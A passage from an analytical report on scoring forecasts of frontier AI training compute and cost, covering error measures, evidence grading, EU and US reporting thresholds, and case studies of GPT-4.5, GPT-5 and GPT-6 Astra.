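An error of 0 means the forecast was exactly right, +1 means it was ten times too high, and −1 means it was ten times too low. Forecasts of double and half the actual cost have errors of the same size, +0.30 and −0.30. This suits the way analysts build forecasts, because they multiply and divide a reference figure, so their mistakes multiply too.

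When there are several forecasts, two averages of their errors are useful. The average without signs gives the typical miss, and the average with signs shows whether the method tends to estimate too high or too low. In Epoch AI's cross-validation of benchmark imputation, the seven logarithmic errors average 0.29 without signs, a typical miss of a factor of 2.0. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 matches the ordinary average of the seven factors, which gives more weight to the worst one. With signs, the logarithmic errors average +0.16, so the estimates were about 1.4 times too high on average. An analyst could correct for this bias, although seven cases are few to base a correction on.

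Many figures also come with an interval, and a score should record whether the outcome fell inside it. The score should also give the interval's width, because a wide interval can contain the outcome even when the estimate is far off. Epoch AI's "speculative" label, for example, allows a factor of 31 either way, so an estimate of 4e24 FLOP for a model that took 1e26 would count as a success despite being 25 times too low.

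A single miss is weak evidence against a 90% interval, which should miss one time in ten. If five forecasts each have a well-calibrated 90% interval and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one misses. However, errors in this field are rarely independent. Forecasts that assume the same yearly efficiency gain will all be too high or too low together, so five misses may come from one mistake.

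The outcome is often a range. If a forecast was 2e26 FLOP and the evidence puts the run between 1e26 and 5e26, the ratio of forecast to outcome is between 0.4 and 2, so the forecast could have been too high or too low. The right entry is "consistent with the evidence", along with both ratios. Calculating an exact error from the middle of the range would be falsely precise.

### Grading the evidence

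The most valuable evidence is a company's own statement about a specific run, such as Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The company knows the answer, and if it publishes the details of the run, outsiders can check that the figures are consistent. An executive's remark on a podcast is much weaker. It usually doesn't define what the figure covers, and it may describe a model the company never released. The company also has an interest in how the figure sounds. If it is raising money, it may want its next run to sound large, and if it is defending its margins, it may want its last run to sound cheap. Company statements should therefore rank highest only when they give a number and say what it counts.

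Audited financial filings come next. An auditor has checked the totals, and a company that misleads its investors in a filing faces legal consequences. But filings report spending by year and by category, so they rarely show the cost of a single run. For a single model, they are mainly useful for setting an upper limit, because the final run cannot cost more than the company spent on all research compute in that period.

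Reported clusters rank third. A press report or a company announcement gives a number of chips, and the analyst converts it into compute:

ceiling = chips × days × 86,400 seconds × achieved speed

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at the speed Meta achieved, 3.4e14 FLOP per second per chip, would perform 2.6e26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the 216 million chip-hours would cost $432 million.

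This figure is an upper limit because every common complication lowers it. The developer may have used part of the cluster for experiments or for serving customers, installed the chips in stages, or stopped the run early. The number of days is usually a guess, and it can be at most the time between the cluster's start and the model's release, minus testing time.

The true figure could exceed this ceiling. At 50% utilisation instead of 35%, the same cluster would deliver 3.8e26 FLOP, and successful training in the FP8 number format could double that. The developer may also have combined several sites. The chips' peak speed gives a limit they could not physically exceed, 7.7e26 FLOP in BF16 and 1.5e27 in FP8, but that limit is too high to rule out much.

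A ceiling can only show that a forecast was too high. Against the 2.6e26 ceiling, a forecast of 1e27 was too high by a factor of at least 3.8. Forecasts of 1e26 and 1e24 would both fit under the ceiling, so fitting under it is weak evidence that a forecast was accurate.

Outside estimates, such as press reports that cite unnamed people, analysts' calculations and imputed figures, come last. Some are careful, but Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 either way even for those it labels "confident". A forecast that differs from such an estimate by a factor of 2 could be closer to the truth than the estimate.

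### When the evidence is not independent

An estimate cannot be tested against the disclosure it was derived from. For example, Epoch AI calculated its figure for Mistral Large from the training cost, so converting that figure back into dollars at the same prices will return the original cost exactly. That match is not evidence that the figure is right. Likewise, the 3.4e14 FLOP per second used for the cluster ceiling comes from Llama 3.1 405B's compute and chip-hours, so it will reproduce that model's compute exactly whether or not it suits any other cluster.

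The problem is harder to see when two works have an undisclosed source in common. Suppose an analyst forecasts a closed model's compute from a curve fitted to the Llama 3 models, and the only later evidence is a benchmark-based estimate fitted largely to the same models. The two figures are likely to agree. If the closed developer needs a third of the compute that Llama 3 needed for the same score, both figures will be three times too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

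Anyone scoring a forecast should trace both the forecast and the cost figure it is compared with back to the facts behind them, such as a token count, a cluster size or a company's remark. If the same fact supports both, the comparison is not evidence that the forecast was accurate. Ten news articles that repeat one leak count as one piece of evidence.

### What the European Union requires

Reports required by law could, in principle, provide better evidence than any of these sources. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union have had to report their largest ones to the European Commission. This duty rests on Article 51 of the AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP in total has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk.

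Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place that start early, because companies reserve their chips in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run. The notification has to give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the company estimated it.

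Such a notification would be a dated forecast in FLOP, made before release by the one party that knows the plan. Because it would be a plan rather than a measurement, a scorer would still have to check whether the company carried it out.

The guidelines allow two methods of counting, both of which outside analysts also use. The architecture-based method is the rule of thumb applied earlier to Llama 3.1 405B, and the hardware-based method uses chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation. A company may use any method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. That is an error of at most about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, far smaller than the uncertainty of any outside estimate.

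The Commission's examples suggest that the two methods can disagree by more than 30%. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission calculates 6.5e23 FLOP from 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. The architecture-based formula would give the same total only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% of their peak or spent part of the time on other work. This supports treating a chip-based figure as a ceiling.

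Cumulative training compute includes more than the final training run but less than all R&D compute. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, except for a list of exclusions that the Commission may change.

| Compute spent on | Does the developer have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
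| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
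| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Two of these rules matter a great deal for comparisons with open-model forecasts. The first covers the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves out. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating ten tokens for each one kept takes about 20 FLOP per parameter. Training on the kept token takes another 6. If the model that generates the data is as large as the one trained on it, the legal figure for this part of the training is more than four times the formula's result. For a developer that relies heavily on synthetic data, the notified compute could therefore be well above a forecast that was accurate for the final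 run.

The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that a company distilling a smaller model from a larger private one doesn't have to include the larger model's training in the smaller one's compute total. The compute used to generate private training data still counts.

The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. That rule would settle whether a company had doubled its compute by training in FP8.

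### Which models a European list could cover

Article 52 of the EU AI Act (full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* page) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It does not require the Commission to publish the models' training compute. Even a complete list would give scorers only a minimum of 1e25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that in 2024.

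The minimum of 1e25 FLOP wouldn't hold for every entry either, since the Commission can designate models below that threshold. It may do so on its own initiative, or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, if it concludes that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may also designate a model that passed the threshold if the developer fails to notify the Commission, and fine the developer.

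A model above the threshold may also be missing from the list. The developer can argue in its notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its compute, citing benchmark scores or forecasts of those scores from scaling analyses. If the Commission agrees, the classification ends. Safety measures are not a valid argument, because the Commission's view is that they reduce a risk the model still presents.

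Designating models below the threshold does not seem to be a priority for the European Commission. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, an internal document shows that the Commission has put off work on the criteria for designating them. The threshold may also change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update because tens of models would soon pass 1e25 FLOP, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* has since described the threshold as "currently under review". If the Commission raises it, a model's absence from the list would no longer mean that it used less than 1e25 FLOP.

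Product names are also an unreliable guide to what counts as a new model, because the Commission treats all versions that one developer builds from the same large pre-training run as a single model. A company can sell several "new" models over a year and need to file only one notification for all of them. The Commission acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

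Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the EU AI Act. This affects nearly all the closed models that a scorer would like to check. GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 all came out before the 2025 cutoff, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it. If GPT-5 came from a new pre-training run, its notification was due by mid-August 2025 under the guidelines. If it was built on the run behind an earlier product, OpenAI may have until August 2027.

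### What the Commission has made public

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its fact page gives the threshold and an address for notifications but names no model. The European Commission's press release on the start of its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), doesn't mention a list. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, also from the Commission, doesn't mention one either, but it states that the AI Office has received information from the developers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission may therefore hold precise figures for some leading models, but it has not released any.

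It may also hold fewer than the law intends. In March 2026, an AI Office official told the news service MLex that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). The office could not punish companies then, but it can now fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered the safety and security of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the companies in the first set, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced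 models. Neither set was about compute, and the act's confidentiality rules apply to companies' answers, so the requests are unlikely to produce figures that outsiders can use.

### Thresholds in the United States

American rules use a threshold of 1e26 operations, ten times the European one. Forecasts for recent frontier models disagree near that scale, so a public statement that a model had passed the American threshold would be much more informative than its inclusion on the European list.

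President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans for models above 1e26 operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. They also had to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 1e20 operations per second at one site, or about 101,000 H100s in BF16. The reports were therefore to give the government a minimum for the training compute of the largest models and the cluster data needed to estimate a maximum. They were not public, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

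California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a general safety framework. Neither document has to include a compute figure. The framework is weak evidence about any particular model, because the requirement to publish one applies once a company has begun to train any model above the threshold, even if it never releases that model.

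A transparency report is more useful if the developer states that SB 53 covers the model. That would put the model's compute at 1e26 operations or more, so a forecast of 3e25 would be too low by a factor of at least 3.3. A report without that statement proves little, because the largest companies already published safety reports before the law existed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any disclosures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 1e26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It defined that cost as the price of the final training run at average cloud rates when training began, an unusually precise definition of a quantity that analysts argue about. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

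A legal minimum is much more useful when there is also a report on the cluster. If a developer confirmed that a model had passed 1e26 operations, and the only cluster it could have used had a ceiling of 2.6e26, the run would lie between the two figures. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1.6e26, and the true value could differ from it by a factor of at most 1.6. That is tighter than the factor of 3 Epoch AI allows for its "confident" estimates. Because the range doesn't depend on benchmark scores, it would be an independent test of a forecast built on them, provided the developer's legal count doesn't include many operations used to generate synthetic data on other machines.

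## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 scored

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size or training compute. It is still the best closed model for testing estimates built from open models, because Epoch AI has estimated its compute in two ways. One estimate infers compute from the model's test scores, using curves fitted to open models. The other is based on the chips OpenAI probably used and is about 3.6 times as high.

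Epoch AI made both estimates after the release, so neither is a forecast. The forecasts proper concern GPT-5 and GPT-6.

### Two estimates of GPT-4.5

Epoch AI used benchmark imputation to estimate that GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP to train and GPT-4o took 3.8e25. It estimated 2.1e25 for the original GPT-4 from reported hardware and training time. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4. At the speed and price used earlier for conversions, training GPT-4.5 would have needed 52 million H100-hours and cost about $104 million.

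The second estimate comes from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, which calculated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the hourly cost of a chip. Epoch AI used this method because it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about FLOP. It placed the run at Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and estimated the number of chips there from satellite images and another outside estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI gave each input a low and a high value, meant as its 10th and 90th percentile estimates.

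| Input | Low | High | Geometric middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size (H100s) | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Duration (days) | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric middle is the square root of low × high. It suits inputs like these, where the uncertainty is a matter of factors and not of fixed amounts. Multiplying the middle values gives:

63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million H100-hours

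185 million hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

185 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.4e14 FLOP per second ≈ 2.3e26 FLOP

The last line uses the speed Meta achieved on Llama 3.1 405B, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the speed of the GPT-4.5 run. Taking all the low values together, or all the high ones, gives the extremes:

| Inputs | H100-hours | Cloud cost | Training compute | Compared with the imputed 6.4e25 |
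|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low | 86 million | $130 million | 1.1e26 FLOP | 1.7 times |
| Middle | 185 million | $390 million | 2.3e26 FLOP | 3.6 times |
| All high | 396 million | $1.2 billion | 4.9e26 FLOP | 7.6 times |

Even the lowest estimate is well above the imputed figure, and it is unlikely because both cluster size and duration would have to be at the bottom of their ranges. If the two are independent and log-normally distributed, there is only about a 4% chance that the run used fewer than 86 million H100-hours.

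The imputed figure's error on the logarithmic scale is log10(6.4e25 ÷ 2.3e26), or about −0.55, which is a factor of about 3.6. That is worse than the method's average miss, a factor of 2.2, but within the 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0 that Epoch AI found when it tested the method on open models. Because the interval is so wide, this result doesn't discredit the method or do much to support it. Under the same hardware assumptions, the true gap has about a one in five chance of being larger than 5.0.

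### How firm the hardware figure is

The hardware figure is itself an outside estimate, and the borrowed speed is the part most open to doubt. If the imputed 6.4e25 FLOP were right and OpenAI used 185 million H100-hours, its chips would have run at about 10% of their BF16 peak, or about 21% in the lowest corner of the range. Both are below the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs.

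OpenAI has given some reasons to think its speed was lower than Meta's. In a discussion of GPT-4.5's pre-training that the company published after the release, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several. Communication between clusters is slower than within one, which lowers utilisation. The participants also said the run performed far below expectations at first and sped up as engineers fixed problems. Tootoonchian called the run the limit of what the old software stack could handle. A run like that could plausibly average 25% of peak, which would bring the middle estimate down to 1.6e26 FLOP, still 2.6 times the imputed figure.

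The estimate could also be too low. At the launch, OpenAI mentioned work on lower-precision arithmetic, and training mostly in FP8 could have raised the middle case to as much as 4.6e26 FLOP. OpenAI also used several clusters, so Goodyear may not have been the only site. Epoch AI's range covers all the clusters if OpenAI was counting separate buildings at Goodyear, but chips at other sites would add to the total.

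In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. This sets a firmer limit on the upper end of the range, because it means GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000, the same as Epoch AI's high value.

Both estimates use data from Llama 3.1 405B, which supplies a point on the imputation curves and the achieved speed. If Meta had misstated that model's compute, both estimates would move in the same direction, so such an error can't explain why they disagree. Otherwise they rest on different evidence, test scores in one case and satellite images in the other, which makes the comparison more informative than most in this field.

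### What OpenAI and the press have said

Tootoonchian said the project aimed for "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. He seems to have meant raw compute, because he was explaining why OpenAI needed more machines than one cluster could supply. If so, the target was 2.1e26 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 and within about 10% of the middle hardware-based estimate.

He may instead have meant effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and the GPT-4.5 run probably began some 21 months later. At the standard estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, algorithms would have improved about 6.8-fold in that time, leaving only a 1.5-fold increase in raw compute, to about 3.1e25 FLOP. The imputed figure lies between those implied by the two readings, since it needs a 3.3-fold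 efficiency gain to make up a tenfold jump. The remark therefore doesn't show which estimate is right, and it describes an aim, not a result.

In December 2024, two months before the release, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, described the project, which OpenAI code-named Orion and then planned to release as GPT-5. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and both had disappointed researchers. A six-month training run "can cost around half a billion dollars" in computing alone, according to the extract of the article republished by OODA Loop.

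The Journal's figure of about half a billion dollars is the nearest thing to a published cost from before GPT-4.5's release, and it is only 1.3 times the middle hardware estimate of $390 million. At $2.12 an hour, it would pay for about 54,000 H100s over six months, also within Epoch AI's range for the cluster. But the Journal was describing what a run of this kind can cost, and it based the number on "public and private estimates". PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* repeats the number and that qualification. An AI-generated abstract of the Journal's article on a bibliography site drops the qualification and states that each of the runs cost about half a billion dollars. All three sources give the same estimate, which is of unknown origin and may draw on some of the evidence Epoch AI used.

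Only one of the two runs can be the final training run, which also affects the comparison. If OpenAI fitted both into the months and the cluster that Epoch AI assumed, the final run might have used only half the chip-hours, which would put its compute at about 1.1e26 FLOP. The imputed figure would still be too low by a factor of 1.8.

OpenAI's prices also suggest that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than the imputed figures indicate. On launch day, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was charging 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers because it was so expensive to run. Running costs depend heavily on the number of active parameters, so GPT-4.5 was almost certainly much larger than GPT-4o. Yet the imputed figures put its training compute at only 1.7 times GPT-4o's. By the rule of thumb used for Llama 3.1, a model with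 ten times the active parameters and 1.7 times the compute would have trained on about a sixth as many tokens. It would be odd for OpenAI to train its largest model on so little text. The middle hardware estimate, about six times GPT-4o's imputed compute, fits the prices better, although prices also reflect profit margins and chip scarcity.

The GPT-4o figure has no comparable test. In the spending analysis, Epoch AI assumed a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for the model, or $16 million to $82 million at the standard conversion. The imputed 3.8e25 lies inside that range, but Epoch AI produced both. OpenAI may well have had enough hardware for more, since 32,000 H100s would deliver about 8.5e25 FLOP in 90 days, but having the chips is weak evidence that it used them for one model.

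### Why the imputed figure came out low

Epoch AI warned of the opposite error, since imputation should overstate the compute of a newer, more efficient model. It therefore declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating. But GPT-4.5 seems to have gained fewer benchmark points for its compute than the open models did.

The choice of reference models probably explains much of this. Epoch AI left out open models that were less compute-efficient than the Llama 3 family. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used only the Llama 3 models, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores extrapolated from them for 2.5e26 FLOP. A curve fitted only to Llama 3 would therefore have assigned GPT-4.5 roughly 2.5e26 FLOP or more, close to the middle of the hardware-based estimate. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different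 benchmarks, but it suggests that Epoch AI's filter, which was meant to prevent overestimates, produced an estimate nearly four times too low.

The filter would cause the largest errors if the efficient open models were efficient mainly at benchmarks. Estimates based on such models would understate the compute used to train a large model mostly on ordinary text. The reports on Orion fit this account. Two days before the launch, Fortune (2025) summarised earlier coverage, writing that the model was better than GPT-4 at some language tasks but not much better at coding and mathematics, which are prominent in benchmarks.

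OpenAI may also have got less from the compute than it hoped. A participant in the company's discussion said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards some kinds of data were the constraint. Once new text runs short, extra compute has to go into training on old text again or into a model too large for the available data, and scores rise more slowly.

On the slopes that Denain found, a score about 7 points below the curve on GPQA Diamond, or 9 to 10 points below it on MATH Level 5, is enough to make the estimate 3.6 times too low. GPT-4.1 is another example of the loose relationship between scores and compute. It came out after GPT-4.5 and outperformed it, so a method that relies on scores alone would assign it more compute, regardless of how much OpenAI used. Epoch AI gave no figure for GPT-4.1's compute.

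These explanations apply to a model with little post-training. The next models' scores were even less closely related to pre-training compute.

### The hundredfold rule and GPT-5

Many people expected GPT-5 to be enormous. A participant in OpenAI's discussion said that the company conventionally treated each whole-number step in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in the months after GPT-5's release, calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training to follow this pattern. Applying the pattern to Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 gives 2.1e27 FLOP.

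Under the same rule, half a step is a factor of ten, which would put GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP. That closely matches the hardware estimate, but it shouldn't count as a successful forecast because OpenAI may have based the name on the compute. Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. The company chose the name GPT-4.5 once it knew how much compute the model had used and how well it performed.

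The rule failed for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) concluded that GPT-5 was the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI gave no figure in FLOP and said the exact numbers were uncertain but the ranking was very likely correct.

Ranking GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 in training compute sets an upper limit for GPT-5, which can be used to test the hundredfold rule. If GPT-4.5 took 2.3e26 FLOP, the projection of 1e27 for GPT-5 was too high by a factor of more than 4, and the projection of 2.1e27 by a factor of at least 9. If GPT-4.5 was at the top of its estimated range, the factors are still about 2 and 4. The forecasters extrapolated from past spending decisions, but OpenAI departed from that pattern.

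### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

The first obstacle was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. At the speed Meta achieved, 200,000 H100s would need about 170 days. He thought that tying up half the company's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He also calculated that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. A three-year interval, which requires a little under fivefold growth each year, might be feasible.

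The second reason was that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until recently, according to Epoch AI, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, researchers found they could scale up post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute to begin with.

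In a round-number illustration, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training for GPT-4.5. A developer could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind of post-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

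The $20 million is not an estimate of what GPT-5 cost, and the $200 million is doubtful for GPT-4.5. In a footnote to the same sentence, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below the roughly $500 million it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. That is more than twice the $200 million in the text and much closer to the $390 million from the hardware inputs. If the tenfold saving is right and GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, the equivalent pre-training run would cost $39 million. That pays for about 2.4e25 FLOP, only slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.

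OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5, or do enough of it on the smaller model to reach the same total. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training at that scale needed experiments, suitable data and time, all of which were scarce. Post-training is also slower and more expensive on a large model, because the model has to be run repeatedly on the training tasks. Meanwhile, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. In You's view, the company had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which OpenAI saw as "a big disaster". A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

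The weak point in Epoch AI's conclusion is the amount of post-training. It cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training would grow to $200 million in eight months, and GPT-5 came out about eleven months after the first reasoning model. Had OpenAI scaled post-training that fast, GPT-5's total could have matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI couldn't have done so because it lacked the data and time, but it has no direct evidence of GPT-5's compute and is relying on its judgement of the company's constraints.

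The ranking holds only for the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecast that GPT-5 would cost more to develop than any earlier model may therefore have been right, even though a forecast of a larger final run was wrong. The ranking could also change if OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5 and an analyst counted that model's compute.

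The frontier formula applied earlier to Llama 3.1 405B allows a forecast built from open models to be compared with the hundredfold rule. It gives about 1.7e26 FLOP for a developer that keeps pace with the frontier until July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5. That is at most about three-quarters of GPT-4.5's middle estimate, so it is consistent with the upper limit. This counts little in the formula's favor, because Ho, Denain and colleagues published the rates behind it four months after GPT-5 came out. If GPT-5 needed something like 2.4e25 FLOP for pre-training and little more for post-training, the formula overstated its compute about sevenfold, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it did.

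### Whether GPT-6 Astra settles the matter

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably be trained on more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, because it would soon make up a large share of the training budget. After that, developers would have to increase total compute again to keep improving their models. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips, including those at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI said the forecast might fail because of shortages of good data and of training tasks.

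OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over eleven months later. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it had built the model on its largest-ever training run, using more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute and OpenAI's claim is accurate, Epoch AI was right. But the statement includes no FLOP count or duration, and "largest" could refer to the number of chips instead.

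Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 or more chips of the Grace Blackwell generation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline but to 100,000 server racks in its text. The number must refer to GPUs, because each rack holds 72 of them and draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 racks would need 14 gigawatts, far more than any existing data centre.

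This type of Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in BF16, around 2.5 times the H100's peak. If OpenAI achieved 35% of the peak, as Meta did, 100,000 of these GPUs would deliver about 7.6e24 FLOP a day. The table shows how long such a cluster would need to reach several totals.

| Total to reach | FLOP | Days on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, middle estimate | 2.3e26 | 30 |
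| GPT-4.5, highest corner | 4.9e26 | 65 |
| The 1e27 once expected of GPT-5 | 1e27 | 132 |

GPT-4.5's middle compute estimate would exceed Astra's only if Astra's training run took less than a month. That is implausible for a run of this size, although OpenAI hasn't ruled it out. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days without naming a source. At that length, Astra would have used 6.8e26 to 9.1e26 FLOP, which is 3 to 4 times GPT-4.5's middle estimate and above even its highest estimate.

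Infobae also puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, but this adds no evidence about the duration because it is the same information in dollars. Running 100,000 GPUs costs $540 million for 90 days at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and just over $1 billion for 120 days at $3.50.

The dates are compatible with a long training run. *GPT 6*, a LifeArchitect web page that tracks news about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was using the first Abilene site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. If he meant Astra, its training was already under way almost six months before its release. But he didn't name the model, and he may have meant an earlier one, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

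It is also unclear what kind of training made up the run. When Stratechery asked whether Astra came from a new pre-training run, Brockman declined to discuss its internal details but said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but not how the compute was divided among them. The division doesn't affect Epoch AI's forecast, which covers the whole final run.

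Epoch AI's forecast is therefore probably correct, but it was easy to get right. GPT-4.5 finished training about two years before Astra's release, and OpenAI acquired far more and faster chips in that time. Epoch AI predicted only that the total would be larger, without saying by how much. A specific forecast, such as 1e27 FLOP, would have been more informative and more likely to be wrong.

The hundredfold rule did far worse for GPT-6 than for GPT-5. Two hundredfold steps up from GPT-4 give 2.1e29 FLOP, which is 230 to 310 times the amount that the duration reported by Infobae implies for Astra. OpenAI's version numbers are therefore not a reliable measure of compute.

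You's forecast for the next milestone is still open. He told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. Astra appears to have come close in total compute. A run of 132 days would have reached 1e27, as would one of about 93 days at 50% utilisation. But reinforcement learning presumably used some of that compute, and You's forecast covers only pre-training.

Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle for much longer. By December 2025, Lee (2025) had calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform around 70 GPT-4-sized runs in 90 to 100 days. That is about 1.5e27 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Huang expects OpenAI's next stage of training to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as Astra, though he gave no date, according to Infobae. At the speed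 assumed for Astra, these GPUs would reach 1e27 FLOP in about 33 days.

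## Claude 3.5 to Claude 4 and Gemini 2 scored

For Anthropic's models, the best evidence is two remarks about cost and the accounts the company published in late 2026, before going public. Google has released nothing comparable for Gemini 2. The outside figures for all these models are estimates made after release, not forecasts.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

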